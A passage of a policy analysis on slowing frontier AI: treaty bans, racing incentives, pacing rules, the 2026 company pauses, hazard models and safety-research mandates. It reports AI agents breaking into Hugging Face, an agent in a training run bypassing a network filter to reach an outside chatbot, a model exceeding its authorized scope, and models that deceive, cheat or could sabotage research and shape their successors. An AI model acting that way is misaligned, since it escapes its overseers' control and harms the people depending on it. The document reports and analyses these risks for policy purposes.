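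The research ban is the hardest part to enforce. Inspectors can count chips, but a new training method may exist only in a few people's notes. Countries would have to rely on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers, and a determined government could hide a small team. The ban might also stop useful work on making AI cheaper. In the United States, a limit on publishing research would raise the same First Amendment problems as limits on training data and weights.

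In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a milder treaty that would let audited development continue above a compute threshold unless public safety institutes ordered a pause. The audits would cover the models and the developer's information security and management. The treaty would preserve more of AI's benefits and might attract more countries. But the safety institutes would have to recognize an unacceptable risk and agree on it, even when the model came from one of their own countries. The institute's draft treaty requires much less judgment about individual models because it bans all training above its limit.

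### The argument over racing

Opponents argue that an American halt would give China the lead. The Los Angeles Times calls this one of the central arguments against sweeping restrictions. Casar acknowledged that people in the tech industry had resisted a mandatory pause without an international agreement. Mondaq reports that the UK government made a similar point when it rejected emergency shutdown powers, saying that blocking access to AI would not stop others from developing or misusing it elsewhere.

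The objection applies strongly to a long halt by one country. If rivals were six to twelve months behind the leading American companies, an American halt would delay the most capable systems by roughly that long. The delay might be longer if rivals had been learning from American models. After that, rivals would build similar systems under a different government, which might take fewer precautions.

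Sanders replies that the two countries should negotiate, as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did over nuclear weapons. His bill would have the new department and the State Department pursue agreements against superintelligence, and its sponsors also favor export controls. The comparison suggests that enemies can reach agreements, but it is less encouraging about verification, because inspectors could count missiles, and software updates could not make missiles more powerful, as they can with AI systems.

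Another reply is that nobody may be able to win the race. President Trump's claim to the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", reported by Roll Call, assumes that the winner would control the system. Sobel told Parliament that a superintelligence would be a rogue power "under no one's command". If so, the country that built it first would lose too.

A simple model shows how much depends on this disagreement. Suppose a government values winning the race with a controllable system at 10 points, a rival's victory at −10 and a catastrophe at −100. The chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if one country races alone and 25 percent if both do, because competition leads each to take shortcuts. If both race and avoid catastrophe, each has an equal chance of winning. The government's expected scores are:

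| | Rival halts | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Government halts | 0 | −28 |
| Government races | −12 | −25 |

The government does slightly better by racing if it expects its rival to race, and better by halting if it expects its rival to halt. Both countries would prefer a joint halt, so the obstacle is a lack of trust, which reliable inspections could remedy.

The answer changes with the probability of catastrophe. If *q* is the chance of catastrophe when one country races alone, racing against a rival that has halted pays whenever

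10(1 − q) > 100q,

which is true if *q* is below about 9 percent. Each country would then be tempted to cheat even if it trusted the other, and the treaty would need penalties as well as inspections. On the other hand, if a two-way race brought the chance of catastrophe above 28 percent, halting would be better even while the rival continued.

These scores are invented, but they show how the dispute depends on beliefs about control. A leader who thinks superintelligence is probably controllable has good reason to race, while one who expects to lose control has good reason to stop and persuade others to do the same. Expert estimates differ so much that two governments could see the same evidence and disagree about which situation they are in. Sharing evidence about loss of control could therefore help a treaty as much as better inspections would.

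### Starting a halt and ending one

Starting a halt based on a compute cap depends little on safety science. Keeping the cap up to date depends on it moderately, because someone has to estimate gains in efficiency, and lifting the cap safely depends on it heavily.

An October 2025 statement organized by the Future of Life Institute calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support. That condition is more relevant than whether a department is fully staffed. But experts' estimates of the danger differ so widely that consensus may take a long time. A minority of scientists could also keep the ban in place indefinitely if the law set no threshold for agreement.

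A long halt would also have drawbacks. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued in a statement from ITIF (2026) that more capable AI could speed up medical discoveries, raise productivity and lower costs for families. In response to this kind of concern, Casar said that his bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. Existing models and specialized ones below the threshold could still contribute to medicine, but the public would lose any benefits that only larger models could provide. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, nonetheless said that a ban would be a positive change for the foreseeable future.

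Ending a halt could also be dangerous if chips accumulated during it. Suppose a halt lasts three years, and each year the number of chips doubles and efficiency triples. When it ends, developers have eight times as many chips and need a twenty-seventh of the computation for the same result, so they could train their next models with the equivalent of 216 times as much computation as their last ones. If training computation doubled every six months before the halt and efficiency tripled every year, the two together grew 12-fold a year. Developers would therefore make a little over two years of normal progress in a single step, and the three-year halt would have delayed progress by less than one year. Evaluators would also have no intermediate models in which to notice new dangers.

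These assumptions are pessimistic, because companies would probably buy fewer chips if they couldn't train larger models, and researchers would find fewer improvements if they couldn't test them at full size. If the number of chips stayed the same and efficiency grew 50% a year, the jump would be only about 3.4-fold, or roughly six months of normal progress.

A government can reduce the jump by limiting hardware during the halt. For example, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would pause construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. A limit on hardware would also slow a country that abandoned a treaty and tried to catch up, though it would restrict computing for unrelated purposes. A government could also lift the cap in stages. If each stage allowed four times as much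 effective computation, a 216-fold increase would take four stages, and evaluators could study the new models after each one. Officials would then need to decide whether the results justified the next stage, using the same imperfect tests that approval regimes rely on.

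## Limits on the pace of development

A limit on pace would let companies keep building more capable models, but more slowly than competition would otherwise drive them to. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing" automated AI research, according to IFP. The letter did not propose a specific rule. Most of the rules proposed by others depend on researchers being able to use the extra time to make later models safer. How much safer depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

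### The argument for slowing down

The best-known case for pacing is *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Anthropic's chief executive published in September (Amodei, 2026). He argues that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer because models increasingly help build their successors. He also points to the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same misalignment could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

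Amodei thinks that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study those faults directly. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need for pacing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

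The evidence that progress has sped up is mixed. IFP reports that Anthropic's Mythos models are on a new, higher trend on the company's own benchmarks, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. There could still be a case for pacing without a speedup, since extra time could be useful at the old rate of progress too. But that case is weaker without evidence about what researchers would achieve in the extra time. Amodei's argument on that point is plausible, but he offers no measurement.

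### Proposals for setting a pace

The AI Futures Project described four options in August 2026. The simplest, which the project regards as a stopgap, is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. Companies would keep earning money but could not train anything. They could still prepare for the restart by generating training data, and their engineers could find cheaper ways to run existing models.

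Minimum shares of computing power could last longer. In the project's example, each company would use at least 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Gan assumes that a developer at full speed uses half its computing power for capability research. Cutting that to 5 percent would set the research back about 20 months if total computing power doubles every six months, because the total would have to double 3.3 times before 5 percent of it equaled what the company used before.

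Inspectors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, because most work involves both. Under the project's proposal, companies would therefore have to publish the code and results from their safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that misused this share to improve its models would pay the full cost of work that its competitors could also use. However, companies would keep their best code out of any research they had to publish, which could make the safety work less relevant to their real models. The suggested minimum share is about 5 percent at first, rising once the publication rules work. Companies would also have to stop buying AI-generated data and stop training on customers' data, since an outside firm could otherwise do their capability work for them.

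Another option limits which models may do AI research. The project's best guess at a rule would let companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier for this work. A model able to sabotage research, or to shape its successor to serve its own goals, would get the opportunity later. The public would also get new models before the companies' own researchers did. People who doubt that AI can rapidly improve itself would have less reason to object, because the rule would change little if they were right. Inspectors would have to decide which tasks count as AI research, and the project thinks they could learn to do this.

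Amodei (2026) proposes a milder version in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which calls for speed limits "to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Common Dreams reports that he suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). If a developer finished a stronger model every 90 days, a 14-day wait would mean its researchers used the previous model for about a sixth of the time. A 90-day wait would keep them one model behind, and the nine-month rule would keep them three behind. A short wait therefore gives people time to inspect each model but hardly slows research.

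The AI Futures Project prefers a rule that limits risk directly. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would keep that risk below a limit, such as 1 percent a month. A company that adopted safer but more expensive methods could then develop AI faster. The estimates would depend on safety cases and share all their current weaknesses. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a hostile government could use a subjective estimate to punish one company, which is harder to do with a compute share that applies to every company.

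The project itself calls the 1 percent limit enormously high, noting that US aviation rules allow at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Per hour, the AI limit is about 14,000 times as high. If three companies each used their full allowance, the combined chance of catastrophe would reach 40 percent after 17 months and about 60 percent after 30.

IFP's proposed thresholds for automated AI research would not slow development until a company crossed one. The company could then move its computing power and staff to serving customers, making models safer or strengthening society's defenses. Progress might still be much faster than today's. People who disagree about the future can accept the same rule because it has no effect unless the danger appears. But nobody has set the thresholds yet.

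The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressively limiting the pace of AI development would be good from roughly when AI fully automates software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. Members disagree about whether to start now. Starting early gives officials practice, and waiting risks starting too late, because people may not agree that the milestone has passed until companies have reached more dangerous ones.

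### The company pauses of 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement-learning training (in which a model improves by trial and reward) aimed at deployment for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). On September 20, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI set no date for resuming and said it first needed confidence in additional safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal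 tests.

Anthropic wrote on August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety and security work was not going well enough. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that smaller research projects continued and that Amodei described the delay as a precaution, not a response to an incident. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its internal use of another during testing.

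These pauses show that a developer can stop a large training run at short notice without a law. They are weaker evidence that companies would stop for a year, or when they would lose their lead by stopping. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A legal limit on all American developers would remove that reason for continuing, at least where the competitors are American.

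### How slowing down can add danger

Gan's economic model, published in November 2026, makes it possible to work out when a slowdown helps. It covers the AI Futures Project's takeoff period, during which capability, F, rises from 0 (fully automated software engineering) to 1 (AI that dominates top experts). The hazard is the rate per month at which an irreversible loss of human control occurs, if it has not occurred already:

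hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S).

Here h(F) is the state hazard, the danger of having a model of capability F in operation for a month. The longer a misaligned model runs, the more chances it has to act against its developers. The step hazard, k(F), is the danger of each advance to a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows. Speed is the gain in capability per month. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and both hazards halve each time it grows by about 0.69. If the monthly hazards add up to H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

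As an invented example, suppose that the state hazard is always 0.02 a month, that the whole rise from 0 to 1 carries a step hazard of 0.3, and that researchers learn nothing about safety. At full speed, the rise takes 18 months. The state hazard adds up to 0.36, and the step hazard brings the total to 0.66, which gives a 48 percent chance of catastrophe. At half speed, the rise takes 36 months. The step hazard is half as large each month but lasts twice as long, so it still adds up to 0.3. The state hazard doubles to 0.72, which brings the total to 1.02 and the chance of catastrophe to 64 percent.

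Slowing down therefore reduces the danger only if researchers learn fast enough to make up for the added exposure. The table repeats the calculation for two rates of learning.

| Safety knowledge gained each month | Chance of catastrophe at full speed | At half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 percent | 64 percent |
| 0.05 | 35 percent | 38 percent |
| 0.10 | 26 percent | 24 percent |

### Promising a limit on danger and a limit on delay

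A government that paces AI might want to promise both that the hazard will stay below a ceiling and that development will not slow so much that a rival takes the lead. Gan asks whether it can keep both promises, starting from the AI Futures Project's example of an 18-month takeoff with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because China learns so much from their models. Adding that year to the original 18 months means the takeoff can last 30 months at most.

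Gan sets the ceiling at 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be 2.82 a month, a rate at which catastrophe would take about 11 days on average. The ceiling therefore requires

2.82 × e^(−S) ≤ 0.0492, so S ≥ ln(2.82 / 0.0492) ≈ 4.05.

In Gan's scenario, a developer that uses its usual 5 percent of computing power for safety gains 0.086 units of knowledge a month, enough to cut all later hazards by 8.3 percent. Using all its computing power for safety would raise the monthly gain to only 0.236 units, because returns diminish. Reaching 4.05 units at that rate would take at least 17.2 months, which fits within the 30 months available.

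If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, it would take 34.4 months, and the government would have to break one of its promises. The two limits are incompatible whenever productivity is below about 57% (17.2 / 30) of the assumed value. Pausing, slowing down or reordering the research would not help, because the developer would still need the same knowledge. Productivity above that level doesn't guarantee success either, because the calculation leaves no computing power for building the final model.

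Gan derived the figure of 0.086 from the AI Futures Project's guess that capping risk could lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treated that cap as a 12-month pause and calculated how productive research would have to be for the pause to have this effect. If the figure applied to Anthropic today, a six-week delay would cut the danger from its later models by about 11 percent.

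### Learning first and developing later

Gan then looks for a plan that keeps both promises. In "learn-then-replay", the developer spends a year with all its computing power on safety research while capability stands still. It then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, a year late. Because its computing power quadrupled during that year, the capability research that previously took half of its computing power now takes an eighth, leaving seven-eighths for safety.

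The developer can keep both promises under this plan if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. It needs more knowledge than the minimum of 4.05 because it is still advancing when it reaches the final model. The step hazard at that point equals the state hazard, which doubles the total hazard and raises the required knowledge to 4.74. At the lowest productivity that works, the developer gains 1.96 in the first year and 2.78 in the following 18 months. Gan's results do not determine whether any plan would work if productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 of the assumed value.

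At that lowest productivity, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. The comparison slightly understates the plan's benefit, because Gan assumes more productive research in the full-speed case. At that higher productivity, the plan would leave a 2 percent chance.

This level of safety would require withholding AI services from customers for 30 months. Gan calculates that customers would lose all of the services' value over the first two years but only 13 percent over five years, because computing power grows so quickly that most of the value comes late. A regulator with evidence that productivity is not lower than assumed could use a less restrictive plan. The developer would learn for 7.5 months, then give customers 39 percent of its computing power during the replay. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value and about half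 of the two-year value, and the chance of catastrophe would be 8 percent.

The real cost could be much higher, because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months regardless of the rule. A company with no customers for 30 months would struggle to pay for the chips. The government might have to lend it money or let it serve some customers during the learning year, which would lengthen the delay or leave more risk.

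### Early or late

The AI Futures Project wants most of the extra time to come late in the takeoff, when advancing too quickly is most dangerous and smarter AI systems can help with safety research. It considers it a drawback that fixed compute shares add most of their time at lower levels of capability. Amodei's argument about the weak models of 2023 similarly implies that time becomes more useful as models become more capable.

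In Gan's basic scenario, a 12-month pause with extra safety research works best at the beginning, when it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. A later pause protects people from less danger, because some of it has already passed, and keeps a more dangerous model in operation while researchers work. If the developer devotes only its usual share of computing power to safety, waiting an extra month does more harm than good after 15.9 months of takeoff.

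An immediate pause is still best if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff. If half of what researchers learn early also stops being useful for later models, the best time to start moves to about month nine. Even then, waiting only lowers the chance of catastrophe from 30 percent to 27 percent. Supporters of a late slowdown therefore need to show both that later research is more productive and that early findings go out of date.

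A ceiling on monthly hazard restricts the choice further, because a pause cannot undo an earlier violation. A developer working at full speed would exceed Gan's ceiling after 13.1 months.

### Comparing six rules

Pauses, compute shares and limits on research models fix how a developer uses its resources. Companies under these rules reach each level of capability on the same date whether or not safety research works, so uncertainty about how productive that research is makes the level of risk uncertain. Under a ceiling, it makes the length of the delay uncertain instead. A ceiling that delays development by 12 months at the assumed productivity would delay it by 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter.

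The table shows Gan's estimates of how six rules would change the chance of catastrophe from a starting 75 percent. Gan adjusts each rule to cause a 12-month delay, except the larger safety share, which causes none. The last column grades how much running each rule depends on safety science, on the scale used for other rules.

| Rule | Change at assumed productivity (points) | Change at a quarter of it (points) | Dependence on safety science |
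|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares for customers and safety | −58.6 | −15.3 | Medium |
| Pause, with the freed computing power spent on safety | −54.8 | −20.8 | Medium |
| Larger safety share, taken from customers | −29.1 | −7.4 | Medium |
| Pause, with everything spent on customers | −12.3 | −6.4 | Low |
| Ceiling on monthly hazard | −10.5 | +24.5 | High |
| Only older models for AI research | −6.8 | +12.1 | Low |

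The rules that move computing power into safety research early get the highest grade, but it is only medium because someone has to judge whether the research is really about safety. The low grades apply only to running a rule, not to deciding when to end a pause or how old a research model should be.

The ceiling does badly partly because Gan's simulated developer advances as fast as the ceiling allows and then stays at the limit, so a modest hazard adds up over many months. Over 30 months, Gan's ceiling would permit up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. Learn-then-replay stays within the same ceiling but spends most of its time far below it. A legislature that wanted to limit risk could therefore cap the total hazard over the whole takeoff, which Gan notes would bound the probability of catastrophe directly.

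The harm from a ceiling when research is weak also depends on Gan's assumption that the full-speed risk is 75 percent at every level of productivity. If the models' inherent danger is held constant instead, halving productivity raises the full-speed risk to 93.5 percent, and the original ceiling lowers it to 88.1 percent. But the ceiling then causes a delay of almost 33 months, far more than the lead allows.

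The estimate for older research models may be too pessimistic. In Gan's equation, the hazard depends on the most capable model, the speed of progress and safety knowledge, but not on which model does the research. The equation therefore leaves out any benefit from keeping a scheming model away from the design of its successor, which is one of the AI Futures Project's main reasons for the rule. Gan also tests a 21-month lag, because a nine-month lag would not use up the year of delay.

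If safety research produced nothing, compute shares would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 points and the 21-month lag would raise it by 16.8. But a 12-month pause at the start would lower it by 4.7 points, because the developer would resume with four times the computing power and pass through the most dangerous levels of capability more quickly. This result assumes that a fast advance is no more dangerous than a slow one of the same size, which is doubtful given the risks of a sudden jump after a halt.

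### What the results depend on

Gan says the numbers follow from one group's judgments and does not present them as estimates. The most important judgment is the 75 percent risk at full speed. When Gan repeats the calculation with lower probabilities, the ceiling falls in proportion, so the required productivity stays the same. But a government might keep the original ceiling. In that case, if the full-speed risk were 10 percent and nothing else changed, the final model's unprotected hazard would be about 0.21 a month instead of 2.82. The developer would need only 1.47 of safety knowledge, which would take a little over six months to acquire, and the minimum productivity would fall from 0.57 to about 0.21. People who think catastrophe is unlikely should therefore expect the two promises to be much easier to keep together.

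A slower takeoff makes less difference to feasibility but increases customers' losses. If the takeoff took 36 months at full speed, the minimum productivity would be 0.50, and learn-then-replay would work at 0.59 or above. Customers would lose 43 percent of the five-year value instead of 13 percent, because they would wait four years for any service. In the basic scenario, the danger also ends when the takeoff does. If the final systems remained dangerous, the 8 percent figure would not cover what happened afterward.

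The calculations also assume that developers obey the rule and that officials can measure the hazard. Compliance would depend on auditors who can see a company's actual work. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies that promised evaluators employee-like access have not fully provided it, partly to protect their intellectual property. An auditor without access to research code could confirm that a company used 25 percent of its computing power for work it labeled safety, but not that the work was actually safety research.

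Gan's model represents rivals only as a fixed allowance of 12 months, so it cannot show how a slowdown would change a developer's lead over them. A real rival might slow down in response, or steal a paused developer's weights and catch up sooner. The AI Futures Project argues that better security during a slowdown could even widen the American lead, because racing ahead with poor security might give China the same models soon after.

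All these results come from a single working paper. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulations and edit the text, and says he checked everything himself. The logic of the feasibility test is simple enough to verify by hand. The comparison of the six rules depends more on the simulations and the assumed shape of the hazard, so a four-point difference in the table is not a good reason for a regulator to choose between compute shares and a pause.

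Researchers would have to measure, rather than assume, how much a given amount of safety work makes later models less dangerous. They could start with a common fault, such as cheating on tests, and record how much it declines per unit of computing power used for safety work and whether the improvement carries over to the next model. Rare attempts to seize control would be much harder to study this way, because researchers might never see one in time to count it.

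## Requirements to fund safety research

A government can increase the amount of safety research even if nobody knows how productive that research is. It can require developers to spend money or computing power on it, or fund it with taxes. Officials could enforce such a requirement now, because they would only have to measure how much developers spend. Whether the requirement lowers the chance of catastrophe depends on what researchers find and whether developers use it.

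### Four designs

The simplest rule would require developers to spend a minimum share of their research budgets on safety. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in 2024) called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The paper describes a third as comparable to spending on capabilities and doesn't estimate how much research would be enough. It cites estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concerned safety.

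The AI Futures Project's minimum is instead a share of computing power, 25 percent in its example. A company could meet it through its own published research or by donating computing power to outside safety nonprofits.

These percentages apply to different totals. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic put about 60 percent of its 2025 compute spending into research and development. For a company with that share, a third of research computing is 20 percent of all computing, so the rule with the larger percentage would require slightly less computing for safety research.

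The government could charge AI developers a levy on the computing power they use and give the money to an independent fund, which would choose the research projects instead of the developers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, a 1 percent levy on this spending would raise about $400 million a year from Anthropic alone. Outside researchers would also need access to the most capable models, which funding alone doesn't provide, so the law could let companies meet part of the levy by providing model access and computing time.

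Governments can also fund research directly. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which started in 2025 with about £15 million, gives grants for research on keeping advanced AI under control. Bengio and colleagues also suggest prizes and advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if it meets a stated standard. These cost little if nobody succeeds, but the government has to be able to recognize success. It could more easily define success for a device that checks how chips are used than for a method of proving that a model has no hidden goals. IFP recommends prizes for verification technology, run by CAISI and funded by philanthropists.

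### What companies and governments spend

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the best public figure for the share of a frontier developer's research that goes to safety. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6 percent of the computing power the company used for AI research went to safety, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The share was 12 percent for research that AI systems carried out themselves.

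If between half and three-quarters of Anthropic's computing went to research, 6 percent of that research computing would cost $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion a year at the spending rate of late 2026. This estimate treats one week as typical and leaves out salaries, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

Public funding is much smaller. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year to cover all of its work. Anthropic spends more than that on computing in a day. Philanthropic grants have also been modest. When Open Philanthropy invited proposals for better capability tests in early 2025, it expected to give $200,000 to $5 million per project.

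These figures can't be added into a reliable total because they cover different years and activities, but they suggest that most of the resources for safety research are inside the companies. A grant program would need to grow enormously to change that, whereas a compute mandate would change it directly.

In 2023, OpenAI voluntarily pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. A fixed amount like this becomes a smaller share as a company's computing power grows. If the total doubled every six months, 20 percent of the original amount would be less than 0.1 percent of the total four years later. A mandate should therefore set a share of current computing power. Gan points out that the White House Accord of September 2026 sets no amount for safety research.

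### What counts as safety research

A company required to do more safety research will want a broad definition of it. Bengio and colleagues list methods for supervising models, making them reliable in new situations and understanding how they work inside, as well as tests for dangerous abilities and defenses against misuse. All of these are relevant to catastrophic risk, but the list also includes reducing bias and reflecting the values of different populations. A company could spend its entire third on those worthwhile problems without making a pandemic or a loss of control any less likely, so a law aimed at catastrophe would need a narrower list.

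Running a safeguard may use a lot of computing power without being research. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working on its main internal platform at any one time. It screened each of their actions in advance and blocked about one decision in 47,000, Soni reports. That screening protects the company today, but most of it produces no new knowledge. Press accounts of Anthropic's figures already mix the two. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, says the 6 to 12 percent went to "safety monitoring", whereas Soni describes it as safety work within AI research.

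The hardest cases are projects that make a model both safer and more profitable. Training a model to follow instructions precisely makes it less likely to do something its users did not want and more valuable to them. Cyber defense is similar. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) states that defenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. That work could count as research on resilience, but it also demonstrates Anthropic's product.

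Anthropic counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work, so its figure for safety research is conservative. A company facing a legal minimum would have reason to count such work as safety research. Suppose that 6 percent of its research is mainly about safety, 10 percent serves both purposes equally, and the rest is about capability. The company could report that 6 percent of this same research is safety work, or 11 percent if it split the shared work evenly, or 16 percent if it counted all the shared work as safety.

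Requiring publication would weaken that incentive. The AI Futures Project also describes an alternative in which the results stay private. Auditors would check that the work was about safety and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability insights in its own models. The government would then adjust the minimum to account for that gain. This would protect trade secrets and let researchers work on the company's real models, but auditors would have to predict the commercial value of unfinished research.

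The spillover from safety research into capabilities could be large. In its forecasts, the AI Futures Project assumes that spending 25 percent of computing power on safety research advances capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent on capability research. Its example leaves only 5 percent for capability research, so the spillover would double the effective computing power for that work.

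### What an inspector could check

Inspectors need records that companies may not keep. According to Gan, Anthropic's registration statement, a document for investors, describes the company as planning and assessing computing power "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". The 6 percent figure relies on best-effort labels. A law could require developers to state the purpose of each large computing job before it runs and to keep the code and results. Inspectors could then draw a random sample of jobs, weighted by computing power. With 400 samples, they could estimate a true share of 25 percent to within about 4 percentage points if they classified each job correctly.

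They would also have to check whether the requirement leads to more safety work than companies would otherwise do. A 5 percent minimum changes nothing at a company that already spends 5 percent. A law could instead require an increase over the previous year, but that would require the least from companies that had done the least, and give others a reason to cut their safety work before the law took effect. A flat minimum well above current levels avoids both problems. A levy may also add less safety work than it funds, because a company that pays into an outside fund may decide that it needs fewer safety researchers of its own.

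Publication is easier to verify, but it is hard to tell when a company has left out results. If a developer tested six methods for detecting deception and published only the one that worked, other researchers might waste months trying the five that failed. They might also trust the published method too much, since one method in six can look good by luck. Developers could register their research questions before starting, as medical researchers do with clinical trials, so that others would notice missing results. Findings that should stay confidential, such as a reliable way to make a model reveal dangerous biological information, could go to a government institute instead.

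### How much learning a larger share buys

Doubling the resources for research seldom doubles the results. The best ideas usually get funded first, and experienced researchers are scarce. In his work on pacing, Gan represents this with an illustrative formula for the speed at which safety knowledge grows:

learning = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(share / 0.05).

The share is the fraction of computing power used for safety research, and learning equals 1 at a share of 5 percent. The first 0.5 stands for what a developer learns without dedicated computing power, for example by studying models already in use. Raising the share fivefold, from 5 to 25 percent, increases learning by about 60 percent, to 0.5 + 0.5 × √5, or about 1.6. Using all computing power for safety research would raise learning only to about 2.7.

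Gan assumed these parameters, and nobody has measured them. The last two columns of the table apply the same formula to two less favorable assumptions he also considers. In one, nine-tenths of learning at the 5 percent share needs no dedicated computing power. In the other, returns diminish much faster, with an exponent of 0.2 instead of 0.5.

| Share used for safety | Main assumptions | Nine-tenths needs no dedicated compute | Faster diminishing returns |
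|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 percent | 1.21 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| 25 percent | 1.62 | 1.12 | 1.19 |
| 100 percent | 2.74 | 1.35 | 1.41 |

A modest gain in learning could still matter, because in Gan's hazard model each advance reduces all later danger. At the research productivity he assumes, a year of research at a 5 percent share cuts later danger to 36 percent of what it would have been, and a year at 25 percent cuts it to 19 percent. If research is only a quarter as productive, later danger falls only to 77 and 66 percent. The benefit of a mandate therefore depends on research productivity, which is unknown, at least as much as on the share the law requires.

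In the formula, learning also depends on the share of computing power spent on safety, not the amount. A company that kept its safety share at 5 percent while its computing power doubled would learn no faster. That may be too pessimistic for experiments that need large models, but it is plausible if research is limited mainly by a shortage of good ideas.

### Who should give up the computing power

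A developer can free up computing power for safety research by using less of it to serve customers or less for capability research. If it takes the computing power from customers, new models arrive on the same dates. If it takes it from capability research, stronger models arrive later, which gives researchers more time but keeps existing models in operation for longer. Gan compares the two options using the AI Futures Project's example of a takeoff with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

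In his main scenario, customers may lose services worth 11.5 percent of what they would have received during the takeoff. That loss allows the share of computing power used for safety research to rise from 5 to about 15 percent, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. The chance falls to 51 percent, for the same total loss to customers, if the developer starts with more than a third of its computing power in safety research and returns to 5 percent halfway through the rise in capability. Starting early helps because computing power is less valuable to customers while models are weaker, and because there is more danger left for early knowledge to reduce. A law that fixes one share for all years would miss this gain, though the advantage of starting early shrinks if findings go out of date.

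Capability research becomes the better source of computing power for safety research when it already uses most of what a company has, because each additional unit then speeds up progress very little. In Gan's scenario, this happens once its share exceeds 64 percent. At least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, but that includes free users and the company's internal use, so the research share could be above or below 64 percent. Which source is better also depends on how much customers value the services they lose, and Gan assumes that value.

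Gan also tests the effect of spillovers, where safety research advances capability too. In most of his cases, a regulator that commits to a fixed safety share without knowing how safety research works adds little catastrophe risk, because nearly the same share is best in all of them. Not knowing whether there are spillovers adds much more, up to 5.9 percentage points in the main case. With spillovers, a given safety share delays new models less and customers lose less, so a better-informed regulator could have required more safety research for the same loss.

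### Whether money and compute can buy progress

Small grants quickly produced better tests of AI models, but rapid progress in capabilities soon made some of them less useful. Open Philanthropy invited proposals for new benchmarks in November 2023, and by early 2025 government institutes had used several of the resulting tests to examine models before release. By then, however, some relevant benchmarks were already close to the limit of what they could measure. On one biology benchmark, a model had matched or beaten people in two of five categories.

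There is less evidence that funding can make models safe. Bengio and colleagues write that training bigger models won't be enough to solve the open problems, and that some may need breakthroughs. They don't know whether researchers can solve these problems in time, but they argue for more funding because researchers have so far done comparatively little work on many of them.

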